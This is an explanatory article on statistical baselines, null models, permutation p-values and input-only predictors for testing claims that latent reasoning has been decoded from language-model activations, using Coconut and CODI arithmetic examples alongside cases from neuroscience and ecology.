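# Baselines and Null Models for Claims of Recovered Latent Reasoning

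## What it means to recover latent reasoning

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries out in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, without writing it as text. Researchers try to recover it with readouts, procedures that turn activations into a statement about what the model computed, such as that it calculated the number 30 or identified Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer Austin. A readout can look convincing even when it has recovered only the prompt, information already built into the readout, or a pattern that a random network would also show. Baselines and null models are comparisons that help distinguish these cases from real recoveries.

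Developers audit their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out, so it matters how much a model can do without it. In 2026 MATS, a research training programme, estimated how long a person needs for the tasks that a model gets right half the time with no written reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the estimate was a little over three minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every year for six years. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that this measures what models could do unseen, which may be more than they actually do, and that some questions test recall.

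Researchers disagree sharply about what readouts have found so far. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the hidden vectors of one family of models as "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues studied the same family in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) and concluded that the vectors are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Much of the dispute is over what researchers can conclude from a successful readout.

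### Hidden states

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. The vector at each position after each layer is called a hidden state.

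After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state *h* at the latest position by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token, softmax(*Wh*). The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Each run through the layers is a forward pass, and an outsider sees only the token it produces.

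### Where the unwritten steps happen

Ordinary transformers can perform more than one reasoning step in a forward pass. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a model can complete by recalling Stevie Wonder and then his mother. For some types of relation, they found evidence of this route in more than 80% of prompts, but the evidence for the second step was moderate on average. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal components representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models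 also use meaningless filler tokens placed before the answer for extra computation.

Latent reasoning models go further, because their designers build the hidden steps in. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, and Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, followed with a second design. Both answer a question in the same way:

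1. The model reads the question and then a special token that opens the latent mode. The final-layer hidden state at that token is the first latent thought.
2. An ordinary model would now convert this vector into a word. Coconut instead uses the vector itself as the input at the next position. CODI does the same after sending the vector through a small two-layer network.
3. The model runs all its layers on the new position, with attention reaching back to the question and to earlier thoughts, and so produces another latent thought. The loop continues until a fixed number of thoughts have gone back in, usually six for arithmetic.
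4. The surrounding software inserts a token that closes the latent mode, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

Aswal and colleagues write the latent thought at step t as hₜ and the next input as eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ). The function g is the identity in Coconut and is learned during training in CODI.

Feeding latent thoughts back into the model increases how much sequential computation it can do without producing readable output. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from Google DeepMind, the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable bottleneck such as a written token. GPT-2 Small, the model in many of these experiments, has twelve layers, so a single forward pass allows twelve sequential layers of computation. Feeding back six thoughts allows about eighty-four.

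Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps. At training stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, two per step in the arithmetic experiments, until no written steps remain. The loss trains each thought to help predict the text that follows, not to encode the step it replaced. CODI trains one network both as a teacher that writes out the solution and as a student that uses latent thoughts. An extra loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, Shen and colleagues report 43.7% accuracy for CODI on GPT-2, against 44.1% for a version that writes its steps and 19.1% for one trained on bare answers. These models are small, but *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both designs to Qwen3-4B,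 which has about four billion parameters.

### Ways of reading activations

A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a label from activations. To look for the first product in an arithmetic problem, a researcher collects hidden states from many problems, labels each with the correct product, fits the probe and scores it on new problems. The logit lens needs no fitting. It multiplies a hidden state by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the model would favor if it were about to write one from that state. It can miss, among other things, ideas that take several tokens to express and directions in the hidden state that match no word.

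A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) mentions two kinds, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, as candidates for use when simpler tools stop working. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method with 30 million features. Activation patching is, strictly speaking, an intervention in which the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the change in output.

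Most of these tools bring something of their own to the result. A probe has seen the labels, and a verbalizer already knows arithmetic.

### Carmen's puzzles

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a good test case from GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8k with about 385,000 training problems and solutions written as bare equations. In the problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she spend? The gold trace, the known correct sequence of steps, is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70.

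A Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small answered 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each latent position and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. The table shows some of the numbers among those tokens.

| Position | Numbers, with rank | Matching part of the gold trace |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd), 30 (10th) | inputs to 10 × 3 |
| Latent 1 | 30 (1st), 20 (3rd), 300 (10th) | result of 10 × 3 |
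| Latent 2 | mostly words, such as "whereas" and "plus" | none |
| Latent 3 | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd), 20 (10th) | inputs to 5 × 8 |
| Latent 4 | 40 (1st), 44 (3rd), 4 (10th) | result of 5 × 8 |
| Latent 5 | 30 (2nd), 332 (10th) | first result again |
| Latent 6 | 70 (1st), 74 (3rd), 370 (10th) | total |

(Latents 0 to 5 go back into the model. Latent 6 does not, because the closing token takes its place.)

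The inputs appear first, followed by their product. The same happens for the sudokus, and the total appears before the model starts to answer. The Carmen example isn't unusual, since the search finds complete gold traces for most of this model's correct answers. The pattern looks very much like step-by-step calculation, but the numbers could have appeared for other reasons, and which of those reasons matter depends on what one wants to claim.

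### Four claims and their rivals

The weakest claim is that the step can be decoded, meaning that someone with the activations can find 30 in them more often than chance would predict. The match could instead come from a readout that allows too many candidates. Ten tokens at each of seven positions give seventy chances of a match, and small round numbers are common in grade-school arithmetic. The lens also returned 20, 44, 74 and 300, which a reader who knows the solution overlooks. Shen and colleagues scored CODI by checking whether the correct intermediate results appeared among the top five tokens. On problems the model had answered correctly, they appeared 97.1% of the time when there was one intermediate result and 75.0% when there were three. No chance rate was reported alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the 75% would remain if the tokens were checked against another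 problem's numbers.

A stronger claim is that the model computed 30 rather than carrying 10 and 3 forward from the question. The alternative explanation is that the readout did the computation. Any activation that preserves the question contains everything needed to derive 30, 40 and 70, so a powerful enough probe, or a verbalizer that can multiply, may derive them itself. The logit lens cannot multiply, so 30 ranking first at Latent 1 is better evidence than the same number from a verbalizer. However, 30 also ranks tenth at Latent 0, alongside 3 and 10, which may only reflect similarity between number tokens. The 3, 10, 5 and 8 are not evidence of computation.

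A model may also answer a factual question from memory, without reasoning through the intermediate step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues consider a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same training text, or it may guess a common answer. They therefore dropped questions whose opening name and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the stricter approach of teaching models invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, so the conclusion about latent reasoning depended on which facts the test used.

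Papers on Coconut and CODI usually aim to support a claim about mechanism, that 30 appears because the model feeds its thoughts back. Hao and colleagues' proposal that Coconut searches many paths at once, breadth first, is one example. Several things other than the feedback could produce the same table. Coconut was trained on many written equations, with two latent positions replacing each one, and that training might be enough to put a product near where it used to be written. Or the model may have finished the multiplication while reading the question, so that the latent positions only copy the result. Extra positions may also help by allowing more computation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats this last possibility as a separate hypothesis, that gains come from added serial compute in any form. Wang thinks the evidence favours the view that reasoning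 happens in hidden states, but considers results from probes alone only suggestive.

Finally, there is dependence, meaning that the model would have given a different answer if the 30 had been a different number. The alternative is that the value is a by-product, present in the activations while the model reaches its answer by another route. In another problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Bailey has some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, so she began with $60. The model answered 140, so its answer did not depend on the 60, but the search still recorded the gold trace as found because 60 was sixth on the list at the answer position. Lindsey and colleagues tested dependence directly in the Dallas case. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so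 a single answer can have more than one source.

These claims grow more ambitious, but they are not strictly ordered. If Coconut computes 30 while processing the question and then uses it, the answer depends on that step, but the claim about feedback is still false.

### Baselines and null models

A baseline is a competing predictor that doesn't use the claimed latent reasoning, and the readout has to score higher than it does. For Carmen's problem, a short program could take only the question as input, multiply the numbers that belong together and add the products. It would produce 30, 40 and 70 without using any activations.

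A null model is a family of randomized systems or data in which the thing claimed is absent by construction. Researchers compare the real score with the distribution of scores from the null model, rather than with a single baseline score. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a small comparison of this sort. For each problem, they also searched the activations for five solution traces drawn at random from other problems with the same number of steps. If allowing ten tokens per position were loose enough to match anything, they would have found the random traces about as often as the real ones, but they found them far less often.

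A method that passes one kind of comparison may fail the other. Carmen's 30, 40 and 70 are specific to her question, so borrowed traces seldom match them and the logit lens passes easily. The question-only program would pass just as easily, though it uses no information from the model. Beating random traces therefore makes coincidence an unlikely explanation but doesn't show where the multiplication happened. Losing to a baseline is also ambiguous, because a crude probe may detect a computation the model really performed and still score below a pocket calculator. Such a score fails to establish that the computation happened, but it doesn't show that there was none.

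## How to set up a test against a null model

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's activations for traces borrowed from other problems. This gave them most of the parts of a formal test: a claim, a score, and a set of random traces for which the claim should be false. A formal test also needs a rule for turning the comparison into a probability, and it requires some care in choosing what goes into the random draws.

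Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe such a test for interpretability methods in general. Applied to Carmen's puzzle and others like it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. State the claim narrowly enough that one can describe its absence. "Coconut reasons in its latent thoughts" is too loose. "The logit lens finds a problem's own intermediate results more often than it finds another problem's" is usable.
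2. Choose the test statistic T before looking at the results. Here T could be the share of test problems for which the search finds the whole trace. For a probe it would usually be accuracy on new problems.
3. Decide what the null model keeps and what it destroys. Giving each problem the trace of another problem with the same number of steps keeps the activations, the length of the traces and the typical size of the numbers. It destroys the link between a trace and its question.
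4. Make B draws from the null model and rerun the whole readout on each one.
5. Compare the real score with the B null scores.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A fair comparison requires fitting a new probe to the random network, with the same tuning and the same freedom to pick a good layer as the probe for the trained model had. If a researcher reuses the trained model's probe on the random network, it will do badly, but only because it was fitted to different activations.

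### The p-value and the added 1

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that the real score came from the same process as the null scores. Nothing then distinguishes the real score from the other B except its name, and every ordering of the B + 1 scores is equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. The real score is as likely to come first as second or last, and each place has probability 1/(B + 1). If b null scores are at least as high as the real one, the real score is in place b + 1, and the probability of doing that well or better is

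p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Ties count against the claim, so they can only make p too large.

The 1 in the numerator is the real score itself, which under the null hypothesis is just one more draw. Researchers often leave it out and report b/B. That looks reasonable, because b/B is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a null score reaches the real one, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it makes a faulty p-value. Call the true tail probability q. Under the null hypothesis q is uniform between 0 and 1, and b follows a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability q. Averaging over q gives

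P(b) = ∫₀¹ C(B, b) qᵇ(1 − q)ᴮ⁻ᵇ dq = 1/(B + 1)

for every b from 0 to B. A researcher who rejects whenever b/B is at most α therefore makes a false rejection with probability (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 draws and α = 0.05 that is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the advertised rate.

The shortcut is most harmful when b is 0. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 permutations. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get an estimated p-value of exactly zero. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove these false positives, because multiplying a p-value of zero by any number still gives zero.

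*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact when no two draws are equivalent to each other or to the original data. Independent draws can repeat, which makes the p-value slightly too large. In Phipson and Smyth's example of two groups of five, with 100 random permutations, none of which reaches the real score, the formula gives 0.0099 where the exact value is 0.0080. With thousands of arithmetic problems to shuffle, repeats hardly ever happen.

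The number of draws limits how small p can get. Twenty draws cannot give a p below 1/21, about 0.048, and a single null score that matches the real one raises it to 2/21. Five reassignments of borrowed traces cannot give a p below 1/6, however large the gap between the real and null scores. Using few draws reduces the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

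Testing more places requires more draws from the null model. A researcher who tests all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small has twelve chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest p-value possible with B draws is 1/(B + 1), so B must be at least 239. With only 20 draws, no layer could pass, however large the effect.

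### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when an analysis doesn't correct for the number of tests. The team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel for a change in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance. After the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

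The multiple-comparisons problem is worse in a human scan, where a typical volume has about 130,000 voxels. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. They also explain the two main kinds of correction. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole set of tests. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Family-wise control suits a claim that a step appears somewhere in the model. False discovery control is more practical for a survey of thousands of sparse autoencoder features, where a few mistakes are tolerable.

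The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it is too strict when they are largely redundant. This can happen with tests on neighboring voxels, which carry similar signals. It can also happen with tests on neighboring transformer layers, which are similar because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it received.

### Correcting for a search with the maximum

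The maximum-statistic correction accounts for this overlap by testing the whole search. On every null draw, the researcher scores all the layers, positions and prompts that the real analysis covered and keeps only the highest score. The researcher then compares the highest real score with those B maxima, using the same formula for p. If twelve layers give nearly the same score, their maximum is hardly higher than any one of them, and the correction raises p only slightly. The null maxima are higher when the layers vary independently, so the real score must also be higher to reach the same p.

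The table shows the smallest number of draws that could give a corrected p-value of 0.05.

| Search | Places searched | Draws with Bonferroni | Draws with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 12 layers | 12 | 239 | 19 |
| 12 layers, 7 latent positions | 84 | 1,679 | 19 |
| The same, with 4 wordings of a verbalizer's prompt | 336 | 6,719 | 19 |

Nineteen null draws are the bare minimum, since the real maximum must then exceed every null maximum. A few hundred are better when each takes little compute. The scores also need a common scale across layers. If one layer's null scores vary widely, most of the maxima will come from that layer and hide a modest but steady effect elsewhere. Subtracting each layer's null mean and dividing by its null standard deviation before taking the maximum largely fixes this.

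The search includes everything the researcher tried, even if the paper doesn't report it. If a researcher tested four wordings of a prompt and reported the best one, the test has to try the same four wordings on each null draw and keep the best score. A simpler alternative is to choose the layer and the wording on half the problems and run one test on the other half. The second half also gives an estimate of the effect that isn't inflated by selection. The winning layer's score on the data used to choose it is partly luck, even when the effect is real, and correcting the p-value doesn't remove that inflation.

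### Samples that are not independent

The argument so far depends on shuffled datasets being exchangeable with the original. This assumption can fail badly, as neuroscientists found when they looked for neurons that track action values, the rewards an animal has learned to expect from each available action. The standard method regresses a neuron's trial-by-trial spike counts on the estimated action values and selects neurons with a significant coefficient on exactly one of them. Several groups had used such methods to report action-value neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

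Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of any task. The standard method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, though about 10% would be expected from two tests at the 5% level. By coincidence, it also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value. In real recordings, the method classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons, even though the action values came from a simulated task that the animals had never performed.

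Action values also drift, because the animal learns gradually. Two slow signals will often rise or fall together by chance over a few hundred trials, and a test that treats trials as independent counts the same coincidence many times. Collecting more trials does not help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the false positives did not decline.

A test with a better null compares each neuron's fit to the action values of its own session with its fit to action values from other sessions, which drift in much the same way. With this test, random neurons passed at about the expected 10%. Among neurons recorded from rats in an earlier experiment, the share that passed fell from 32% to 3.6%.

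Three years later, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* that this null could be too strict. In their experiments, the more rewarding side switched at the start of every block, and blocks had similar lengths. Action values from one session therefore resembled those from another, or their mirror image, so the activity of a true action-value neuron could fit action values from a different session rather well. Using three other kinds of surrogate data, they found significant signals in seven of eight rat brain areas. Several areas, including part of the striatum, also passed session permutation. Shin and colleagues agreed that the conventional test produces too many false positives, but their results seem to considerably weaken the suggestion that the striatal signals were mostly an artefact.

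Language-model data have similar dependencies. Attention spreads information between tokens, so ten neighboring tokens from Carmen's problem are not ten independent observations. A dataset may also contain fifty versions of the puzzle with new names and numbers. If all fifty have the label "multiply, then add", a probe trained on ten of them can score well on the other forty by recognizing the wording. Shuffling the labels one problem at a time gives different labels to versions of the same template, which makes the null scores too low. The researcher should shuffle labels by whole template, and keep each template entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Phipson and Smyth similarly recommend permuting samples rather than genes in genetics, because genes are seldom independent of one another.

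Comparisons between trained networks can also be dependent. Five training runs give ten pairs to compare, but those pairs share the same five networks. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* accounts for this dependence when it measures how far sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn the same features.

### What the null keeps and what it destroys

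A correctly calculated p-value is still misleading if the null model is wrong. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, looked for small wiring patterns that occur unusually often in biological and engineered networks, such as the feedforward loop, in which X connects to Y and both connect to Z. They compared each real network with up to 1,000 randomized versions in which every node kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, they counted 125 feedforward loops, against 90 ± 10 in the randomized versions. A four-neuron pattern called the bi-parallel occurred 227 times, against 35 ± 10. They suggested that the feedforward loop may help process information, for example by filtering out brief fluctuations in a signal.

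Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, pointed out that neurons mostly connect to their neighbors, which produces clusters of all kinds. The randomization had ignored distance. They placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. The model had no selection for function, yet the feedforward loop, the bi-parallel and a third motif from the worm were all significantly overrepresented. They also grew networks by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, and got too many feedforward loops with one version of the rule and too few with another.

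The original test correctly showed that the worm's wiring isn't random once its connection counts are fixed. It could not show that evolution had favored the motifs, because the null model left out geometry as well as selection. *Coarse-Graining and Self-Dissimilarity of Complex Networks* describes a stricter null model, in which the randomized networks also preserve each node's clustering, the tendency of its neighbors to connect to each other. In a protein signaling network, this left somewhat fewer treelike motifs.

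Ecologists had already been arguing about the opposite danger, that a null model can retain the effect it is meant to remove. In 1975 Jared Diamond proposed that competition keeps some bird species off the same islands. Part of his evidence was that certain pairs form a checkerboard, in which an island has one species or the other but never both. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that chance also produces checkerboards. Their null model placed species on islands at random, but kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. It also restricted each species to islands with about as many species as those where it really lived. Compared with these random arrangements, the patterns in several island groups looked much less remarkable. Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected in 1982 that competition had helped to determine the numbers the null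 model held fixed, so the model still included the effects of competition.

For example, suppose two species live on two islands, one on each. If the null model preserves the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupies, the only other arrangement swaps the two species, which is also a checkerboard. Every null draw has the pattern, so p equals 1 and the test could never have detected competition. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research programs as networks, identifies the same problem with one of its patterns, an output with at least three contributors. Randomization that preserves each node's number of links of each type cannot change how many such outputs there are, so the difference from the null is always zero.

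A null model for testing a readout can keep too little or too much. If the comparison traces for Carmen's problem contained random numbers up to 1,000, the real trace would win easily because its numbers are small and round. Borrowed traces are a better null, though the question-only program would beat them too. A null keeps too much if the model multiplies 10 by 3 in its first six layers and the researcher randomizes only the last six. The 30 may survive in the null networks' hidden states, in which case the real model will look no better than they do.

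I find no null model that avoids both problems for every claim.

The null model must be chosen to fit the rival explanation that the researcher wants to exclude. It should preserve whatever would be present if that explanation were true, and remove only what the claim adds to it.

### How large the difference is

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of the measurement, so a smaller effect can be significant when a larger one is not. In Milo and colleagues' food web for Little Rock Lake, chains of three species occurred 3,219 times, against 3,120 ± 50 in the randomized webs, and this 3% excess counted as significant. The excess on St. Martin Island was 4% (469 against 450 ± 10) but did not count as significant. A report on a readout should therefore give the real score, the mean and spread of the null scores, and the difference between the real score and the null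 mean in units such as percentage points.

The choice of reference matters as much as the size of the gap. Méloux and colleagues found that some probes that did much better than random guessing had little or no advantage over randomized networks. Similarly, in the shorter training runs of the study of sparse autoencoder reproducibility, reconstruction error seemed to have settled, but the similarity between features from different seeds was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

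When a readout and a baseline are tested on the same problems, a paired test such as McNemar's makes better use of the data than an unpaired one. McNemar's test counts only the problems that exactly one of them solves: r solved only by the readout and s solved only by the baseline. If the two are equally accurate, each of these r + s problems is equally likely to have been solved by either. In that case, for reasonably large counts, (r − s)²/(r + s) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

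Suppose a readout solves 800 of 1,000 problems and an input-only predictor solves 770. If r is 40 and s is 10, the statistic is 18 and p is about 0.00002. If r is 200 and s is 170, the lead is still 30 problems, but the statistic is only 2.4 and p is about 0.12. The two accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish these cases. The coin tosses must still be independent, so problems that share a template cause the same trouble as before.

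### When the result is not significant

A test can miss effects that exist. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's permutation test detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that encoded an action value, so a neuron that failed the test might easily have encoded one.

They also found this mistake in the standard definition of an action-value neuron, which requires a significant correlation with one action value and no significant correlation with the other. They simulated neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action, which is related to both values. The method labeled 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons because one correlation reached significance and the other happened not to. Someone who finds 30 at layer 8 but not at layer 7 and concludes that layer 8 did the multiplication makes the same mistake. Supporting that conclusion requires testing the difference between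 the two layers directly.

Showing that an effect is absent or negligible requires a different design, such as an equivalence test. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say five percentage points above the null, then checks whether the confidence interval for the effect lies entirely below it. An interval from −1 to 2 points would support the claim that any effect is negligible. An interval from −4 to 15 points would be inconclusive, though both results are "not significant". It also helps to plant a known signal in the activations and confirm that the readout can find it.

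### Explanations that are not unique

Even a well-chosen null model rules out only the explanations it represents. Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead-salmon results "a low bar" because they think interpretability has a deeper problem. Many of its questions are not identifiable, meaning the available evidence fits several incompatible answers equally well.

An interpretability task can be defined by three choices: the questions an explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences that don't matter. If several explanations tie for the lowest expected error, even unlimited data would not break the tie.

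Their smallest example is a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the output perfectly when the other is switched off. So "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "both produce the output" all have zero error as explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B, because they play identical roles. All three explanations could also comfortably beat a null model of random networks, since they all reproduce the behavior.

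Further interventions distinguish between the explanations. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the real network output 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 likewise rules out the explanation that mentions only A, leaving the one that includes both nodes. In general, adding questions can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. This example is easy because its designers knew which interventions would separate the two routes. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

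Méloux and colleagues accept that a network may really implement one particular algorithm even if researchers can't distinguish it from the alternatives, but they argue that anyone hoping to recover that algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Their broader claim, that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, is harder to assess. The toy network proves that the problem can occur, and exhaustive searches of other small models have found many incompatible explanations. We are less certain how often the problem arises in large models, although Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut beside the two-step route from Dallas to Austin, which is the kind of redundancy that causes it.

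A good null test may be enough to show that 30 can be decoded from Carmen's second latent thought, because that claim doesn't require a unique account of how the model works. But to show that the model reached 70 by adding the 30 and the 40 held in its latent thoughts, a researcher must also rule out a second route from the question to the answer. Adding more null draws won't rule it out if every draw lacks both routes.

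## Predictors that see only the input

An input-only predictor is a baseline that receives the prompt but none of the target model's activations. The short program that solves Carmen's puzzle from the question alone is an example. If a readout scores no higher than such a predictor, its score is no evidence that it found anything inside the model. This test often takes only one extra run. Its theoretical difficulty is that an input-only predictor with unlimited computing power can always do at least as well as a readout of a single fixed model.

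### Activations add no information

A model computes its activations from the prompt, using weights that stay fixed. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, followed this fact to an awkward conclusion about probes. They measured what a representation R reveals about a label T by the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing R. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that processing cannot add information. If R is a function of the sentence S, then I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

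The two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations. This assumption is mild, since there are only countably many sentences and the space of real vectors has ample room to keep them apart. (The proof ignores rounding.) Carmen's question fully determines the first product, 30, so the question and the activations both contain all the information about it. The difference in information is therefore zero whether or not the model multiplied anything.

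Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language and nothing about the representation. Their own measurements show that real probes are not perfect. The team predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from multilingual BERT, which reads whole sentences, and from fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish, its estimated gain over fastText was −4.2%. The theory rules out a negative gain, since BERT's vectors also identify the word, but the probes had failed to find the best function from limited training data. When the baseline was word vectors learned from scratch, the Turkish gain became +17.1%. These numbers measure how easily a probe can extract the label, a notion that Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define properly.

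### Usable information

A definition had appeared two months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in code. It contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but only for someone with the computing power to break the code. They therefore fix in advance a predictive family V, the set of functions that the predictor may use. Writing f(y | x) for the probability that a function f gives to label y after seeing x, they define

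H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that functions in V can approach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can approach without an input. The V-information, or usable information, is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y | X). V must allow the predictor to ignore its input, so that this difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. Similarly, a model that multiplies 10 by 3 may make 30 available to a probe that could not have computed it from the question.

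It is tempting to let V be the linear probes and assume that they cannot multiply. A linear regression can't, because ab is not a weighted sum of a and b. But a linear classifier with one output for each possible product can. Suppose the input marks each factor in its own slot, and give answer y the score

2 ln y (ln a + ln b) − (ln y)² = (ln ab)² − (ln y − ln ab)².

A linear classifier can find the product of two numbers, a and b, from the prompt alone if they appear in fixed positions. It scores each candidate answer y by adding a term for a, a term for b, and a constant, and these can be chosen so that the score is highest when y = ab. Given 10 and 3, it returns 30 without using a language model. It is therefore safer to train the same probe on the prompt as well and see how well it does.

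Subtracting one score from the other has a flaw of its own, because the two probes may succeed on different examples. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation would lose badly to plain word vectors, although it contains exactly what they lack. The usual comparison and their replacement are

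baselined: Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

conditional: Perf(B, φ(X)) − Perf(B, 0),

where B is the baseline representation, φ(X) is the activation, and Perf is the score of a probe on new data. In the conditional version both probes receive B, and the second receives zeros in place of the activation. The activation then gets credit only for what it adds. With log-probability as the score, the difference estimates the conditional usable information, H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

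Switching from baselined to conditional probing can change a conclusion. In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, baselined probing measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the second layer retaining less information about the word itself.

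### From label counts to a strong language model

The choice of V is in effect a choice of opponent. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Predictor | What it can use | What a readout excludes by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | An unbalanced test set |
| Word counts | Which words occur, but not their order | Telltale vocabulary |
| Token embeddings | Each token's fixed vector | Similarity between words or numbers |
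| Small trained text model | Word order and patterns learned from labeled examples | Patterns that a modest network can learn from the text |
| Strong language model given the prompt | The whole prompt, general knowledge and arithmetic | Solving the task from the prompt |

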